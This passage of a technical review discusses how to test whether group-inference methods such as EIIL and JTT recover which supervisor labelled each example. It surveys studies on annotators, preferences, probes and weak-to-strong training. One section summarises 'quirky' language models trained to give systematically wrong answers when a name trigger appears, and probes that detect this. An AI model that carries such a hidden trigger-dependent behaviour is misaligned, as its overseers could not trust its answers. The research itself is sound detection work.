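The test needs a recorded supervisor s for each label. The tester sets s aside, runs the method on the inputs and labels, and obtains a group g for each example. The mutual information between s and g then measures the match. But this number can mislead. In the worked example, supervisors C and D produced a match of 0.06 bits only because they received different shares of the blurred photographs. The tester therefore also needs the match among examples of equal difficulty:

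I(s; g | d) = Σ_d p(d) Σ_{s,g} p(s, g | d) log₂ [ p(s, g | d) / (p(s | d) p(g | d)) ]

Here d is a difficulty level, such as clear or blurred. The formula calculates the mutual information within each level and averages the results. It gives zero for C and D. It gives about 0.08 bits for A and B with 300 blurred photographs, compared with 0.02 when the tester ignores difficulty. A labelled correctly and B labelled by the background, and the blurred photographs had hidden most of that difference.

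The difficulty measure should not depend on the recorded labels. With two classes, JTT's error set consists of the examples whose loss is above log 2. If the tester used that loss as d and divided it into narrow bands, the formula would give almost zero whatever the supervisors had done. Safer measures would be the blur in a photograph or the size of the numbers in a sum.

Another check is to shuffle the groups many times within each difficulty level, which keeps the same number of clear and blurred photographs in each group. For C and D, the shuffled partitions score about 0.06 bits, the same as the real one, so the real partition matches the supervisors no better than difficulty alone would. For A and B, the shuffled partitions score close to zero. Shuffling also shows how large a match to expect by chance, which matters when there are many supervisors. With 84 supervisors and 5,457 examples,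 a random division into two groups scores roughly 83 / (2 × 5,457 × ln 2), or 0.01 bits.

A low score could mean that the method failed or that there was little to find. To tell which, the tester can train a classifier to predict the supervisor, using the names for part of the data, and test it on the rest. The information available to it has two parts:

I(s; x, y) = I(s; x) + I(s; y | x)

The first part is the information the example carries about its supervisor without the label, either because of how examples were routed or because the supervisor wrote it. The second part comes from supervisors labelling the same kind of example differently. For A and B, the first part is 0 bits and the second is 0.18 bits. A real classifier will miss some of this information, so its score is only a practical upper limit.

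| Match with supervisors | Match at equal difficulty | Trained classifier | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The groups partly reflect the supervisors |
| High | Near zero | High | Supervisors received examples of different difficulty |
| Low | Higher | High | Hard examples hide a difference between supervisors |
| Low | Low | High | The method misses information that is in the data |
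| Low | Low | Low | The inputs and labels reveal little about the supervisors |

A shortcut could still explain the first row if one supervisor received most of the ducks on grass. The tester can check this by also holding fixed whether an example is a conflict item. For A and B without blur, this raises the background model's score from 0.08 bits to the maximum of 0.18, because the model's error set contains all of A's conflict items and none of B's.

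### Partial versions of the test

No published study seems to have run this test on EIIL or JTT. Creager and colleagues judge inferred environments by how well an invariant learner performs with them, which measures their usefulness, not where the labels came from.

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) compared inferred environments with hidden ones, using artificial graphs made of a stable part and a shortcut part. In its example, the stable part disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments, while the shortcut disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. When the environments are pooled equally, both parts disagree 20% of the time. Two inference methods designed for graphs, MoleOOD and GIL, failed to recover the environments and did worse than ordinary training. No method could succeed reliably here because swapping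 the roles of the two parts gives the same pooled data, much as with the coloured digits in *ZIN*.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) came closer to the supervisor problem in *MiCRo*, a study of chatbot preferences. They used pairs of answers that people had rated on several criteria, five in one dataset and nine in another. For each criterion, they labelled each pair by which answer had the higher rating. They then mixed the labels from all the criteria and dropped the pairs on which every criterion agreed. The same pair could therefore appear several times with conflicting labels and no record of which criterion produced each one.

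Their model has several output heads, each with its own scoring rule, and a router that weights the heads according to the prompt. After training, they tested every head on every criterion and reported the best head for each. These heads averaged 92.1% accuracy on the nine criteria and 81.1% on the five, compared with about 66% and 76% for a model with one head. The single-head model chose the answer rated higher for scientific rigour only 33% of the time, evidently because the other criteria outweighed rigour.

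The heads had learned some of the differences between the hidden criteria. But choosing the best head requires test labels from a known criterion, and Shen and colleagues don't report how often the model assigned a training label to the right criterion. Accuracy can be high even when one head serves several related criteria. Removing the unanimous pairs also made the task easier. In the worked example, the same step would have removed the 800 photographs on which A and B agree.

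### What a classifier can learn about the supervisor

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained the language model BERT to recognize the five most productive workers in each of three datasets. They also tested whether adding the worker's name to each example helped BERT with the original task.

| Dataset | Examples | Workers | Accuracy without names | Accuracy with names | F1 for recognizing productive workers |
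|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | 0.80 for the most productive |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | below 0.5 |

The gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12), while the gains on the other two are statistically significant. In all three datasets the workers wrote the text themselves, so the input contained their vocabulary and habits. These scores therefore measure how well a classifier can recognize an author. Recognizing someone who only chose labels would probably be much harder, because an input such as a photograph of a duck contains nothing from the person who labels it "waterbird".

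Geva and colleagues also tried to separate a worker's habits from the difficulty of the worker's examples. They trained BERT without one worker's examples and tested it only on those examples. They then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples into the training data, keeping the training set the same size. This should raise accuracy quickly if the worker's habits had been missing from the training data, but make little difference if the examples were simply hard. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for the top workers in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but hardly changed in MultiNLI, where differences between workers seem to come mostly from difficulty.

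The same procedure could test a group found by JTT. A rapid rise would suggest that the examples share a pattern the model can learn, and no rise would suggest random slips or examples too hard for the model. However, the procedure would not distinguish supervisors from shortcuts, because a model can learn from a few ducks on grass that the background is unreliable, just as it can learn B's labelling rule from a few of B's labels.

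MultiNLI would suit the full test, because researchers have already measured JTT's error set on it and there is a record of the workers. However, a match with the error set could reflect the workers' writing style as well as their mistakes.

*Who's Your Judge?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) studied supervisors who only give scores. It trained a classifier to tell people's ratings from those of language models, using the scores and features of the rated text such as its length, style and complexity. On a dataset of preferences between two answers, the classifier reached an F1 of 63.9% from a single judgment and 85.0% from 16 judgments known to share a source. If people and models were equally common and the errors were balanced, these scores would correspond to about 0.06 and 0.39 bits of information about whether the judge was a person or a model, out of a possible 1.

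In a shuffled file, each judgment has to be attributed on its own, and a simple choice between two labels provides even less information. When Li and colleagues reduced the preference scale to the direction of the preference, their classifier's F1 fell from 72.9% to 57.7%. On another dataset, where each judgment had several scores, mixing judgments from up to ten language models lowered F1 from 99.8% to 66.9%. Models whose answers people rated more highly were also harder to detect. The classifier was trained on the true sources, so a method that lacks them should do no better on the same data.

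### What the names are worth

Predicting each supervisor's labels separately can improve the final model, even when the goal isn't to identify careless supervisors. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) showed this in an early study of photographs used to screen for diabetic eye disease. Two doctors gave the same grade on a five-point scale only 55.4% of the time, and doctors who regraded an image repeated their first grade 70.7% of the time.

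The baseline network learned the doctors' average opinion and got 23.83% of the test images wrong, judged against grades that three specialists had agreed on by discussion. Guan and colleagues gave the network a separate output for each of 31 doctors, trained each output only on the images that doctor had graded, and then learned how much weight to give each output. This version had the lowest error of those they tried. Letting the weights vary from image to image didn't reduce the error further, which suggests that the doctors' overall reliability mattered more than any skill with certain images, or that there was too little data to learn such skills.

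They also showed that knowing who gave each label matters less when the errors are random. On handwritten digits, a small network had a test error of 1.01% with correct training labels. When they changed half of the labels to random wrong digits, the error rose only to 2.29%, and with 80% changed it was 8.23%. Random errors largely cancel out in a large dataset, but errors like B's don't because they are all in the same direction.

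Newer methods group supervisors with similar opinions instead of modelling each one. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how often each pair agrees. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) trains a model to predict each annotator's answers, clusters the model's internal representations, and checks whether the clusters match the annotators' demographic groups. This is a form of hide-and-recover test, but it hides the annotators' demographic groups rather than their identities. Both methods require a record of which answers came from the same annotator, so neither would work on the bird file.

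### Votes and preferences without names

Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024), in *More Labels or Cases?*, used a dataset of 1,514 sentence pairs, each with 100 anonymous votes on whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They fitted a mixture model in which each pair has one hidden true class, and each class has its own probabilities for the three possible votes.

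Among pairs with a majority for "neither", the model assigned 6.9% to "follows" and 9.8% to "contradicts". For example, 60 votes for "neither" and 40 for "contradicts" point to a contradiction, because a pair that was truly "neither" would normally attract some votes for "follows" as well. The estimates varied widely with five votes per pair and were fairly stable with 25. However, the model groups sentence pairs rather than voters, and it assumes that all voters are equally skilled. Gruber and colleagues recommend using the voters' identities when they are available.

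Preference data raise a similar problem. Suppose 80% of users slightly prefer answer A and choose it 61% of the time, while the other 20% strongly prefer B and choose it 95% of the time. The average strength of preference favours B. But the pooled choices split almost evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, when there are at least two types of user, no algorithm can learn to rank answers by average preference without information about the users.

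Knowing which supervisor gave each label doesn't remove every ambiguity about why they chose it. *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives the example of a user who always pays attention and has a 60% chance of preferring one answer. Another might always prefer that answer but pay attention only 20% of the time and choose at random otherwise. Both users would choose it 60% of the time, since 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The paper adds a penalty to its fitting procedure that favours some explanations over others.

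A correct assumption about the annotators can replace their names. In a toy problem with two annotators, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered both sets of preferences from choices that didn't record who made them, after specifying that there were two annotators and how each one chose.

Response times are another possible source of information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Jordan, 2026) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and so decides faster when the preference is strong. In the example above, nearly all the quick choices would be for B, while the slow ones would lean towards A. Jordan proves that the resulting estimate approaches the true average preference as the data grow, even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. The method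 doesn't recover individual preferences, and it needs recorded response times, which the bird file lacks.

### Language models trained to answer as two people

A ready source of data for the full test comes from Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They built 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers. Every question has a correct label, a second label that follows a systematic but mistaken rule, and a difficulty score. They then trained language models to give the correct answer when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and the mistaken rule's answer when the name was "Bob". Three of the datasets show how this works:

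| Question | When Bob says yes | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | The first digit of the result is one too high | Size of the smaller number |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | It is the region's largest city | Higher for smaller cities |
| Does the first sentence contradict the second? | The second contains a negation word | How well smaller language models do |

Someone could run the test by assigning each question to Alice or Bob, keeping that supervisor's label, deleting the names and applying EIIL or JTT. Random assignment would show whether the groups match the supervisors when difficulty doesn't affect who labels a question. Sending most of the hard questions to Bob would add a known amount of this routing confound. For sums and cities, the difficulty score depends on neither the recorded label nor a trained model, as the conditional formula requires. In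 the third dataset, Bob follows the same shortcut that researchers have marked in MultiNLI.

In a related test, Mallen and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the activations at each layer of a model to predict whether an answer was correct. They recorded the usual pattern of the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far other questions departed from it. They compared Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions, which keeps difficulty roughly equal. A randomly chosen question of Bob's departed further from the pattern than one of Alice's about 94% of the time, averaged over the supervised probes and 11 datasets. The score was nearly perfect on most datasets but lower on three, including the one about capitals, where the models had hardly learned to answer differently for Bob.

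Supervisor and difficulty can therefore leave separate traces inside a model. But every prompt included the supervisor's name, which indicated whose answer to give. A model trained on the pooled labels without names would have to learn a blend of the two, and nobody seems to have checked whether its activations would still separate them.

Another result suggests that examples from a trusted source are important. Two of the probing methods don't use labels for training, so in principle they could learn from all the questions at once. When trained on Alice's easy questions, each recovered 54% of the performance gap between probes that followed Bob and probes that followed the truth. When trained on all of Alice's and Bob's questions, they recovered only 15% and 36%.

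### Sorting labels by reliability

Recent work on weak-to-strong training is mostly about which labels to trust. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict, from a weak model's internal state as it finishes an answer, whether that answer is correct. They train the network on questions with known answers, then use it to score the weak model's labels on new questions. The strong model trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

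On multiple-choice questions, 98% of the selected labels were correct. A 13-billion-parameter student model scored 73.8% before training and 74.7% after training on a random selection of the weak labels. It scored 80.9% with the trusted labels, close to the 81.2% it reached with true labels. The scores transferred well to new questions of the same type, but less well to a different type of task.

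Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that the selected examples also form an easy-first curriculum, so the trust score partly sorts by difficulty. The method needs the weak model's internal state for every label. In the bird file, at most the small classifier's 3,000 labels could have one, and the team would have to know which labels those were. If the team still had the classifier, a simpler check would be to run it again on all 10,000 photographs. Assuming it gives the same answer each time, any label that differs from its answer must have come from a person.

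Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, don't need internal states. They train a model to judge the individual steps of reasoning about how cells respond to genetic changes. Several automatic supervisors label each step as correct or incorrect. Some are language models that read the step, and others continue the reasoning several times and check how often it reaches the right answer. The method then calculates two scores:

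- Self-consensus is 1 minus the variance of the supervisors' labels on the step.
- Neighbourhood consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps.

Each of the two scores can be high or low, which gives four categories. Chan and colleagues select training data so that the categories are about equally common, and can exclude the labels in any category from the loss. They report competitive performance with fewer labelled steps.

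The scores don't use the supervisors' names, but they need several labels per step. With a single label the variance is always zero, so self-consensus and neighbourhood consensus are both 1 for every step, and the whole file falls into one category. Even with several labels, the categories describe how much the supervisors disagree, and supervisors can agree on a mistake. Three copies of B would agree that a duck on grass is a landbird, and would also agree on similar photographs, so the wrong label would be placed in the most reliable category.

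Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, study a theoretical model in which each answer depends on an unobserved concept, and the concepts occur in different proportions in the original data and the new task. They prove that training on the weak labels and having the strong model correct those labels both leave an error that more data cannot remove. A third procedure converges to the right answer by combining the weak labels with correctly labelled data from the original task. It also assumes a known mathematical form for each concept's answers, and they describe it as idealized and possibly impractical. The bird file provides neither the correctly labelled data nor the known form.

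### Choosing among known supervisors

Even a complete record of who labelled what may not show which supervisor to learn from. Li and Cai (2026) point out in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a student model inherits only the errors it can represent. If a supervisor's mistakes depend on a feature the student cannot use, the student filters them out, so a less accurate supervisor can be the better teacher.

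Their example has three independent features, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. Supervisor 1 answers 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 answers −2u + z − v. The truth is either u/2 + v or its negative, and unlabelled data look the same in both cases.

| Truth | Squared error of supervisor 1 | Squared error of a student trained on supervisor 1 | Best weight on supervisor 1 |
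|---|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | 5/8 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3/8 |

In the first case the student does worse than its supervisor, and in the second it does better. No procedure can determine which case applies from the supervisors' answers alone, however many there are, but a small number of correct labels can be enough. For m supervisors, the number of labels required depends on at most m − 1 unknown quantities, regardless of how many features the student has.

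These results cover squared error and students that learn linearly, so they may not carry over exactly to deep networks. The method also needs a separate, named set of answers from each supervisor, with all sets covering the same kinds of input. In an anonymous file, the routing has already set the proportions in which the supervisors' labels are mixed, so nobody can give one supervisor more weight than another.
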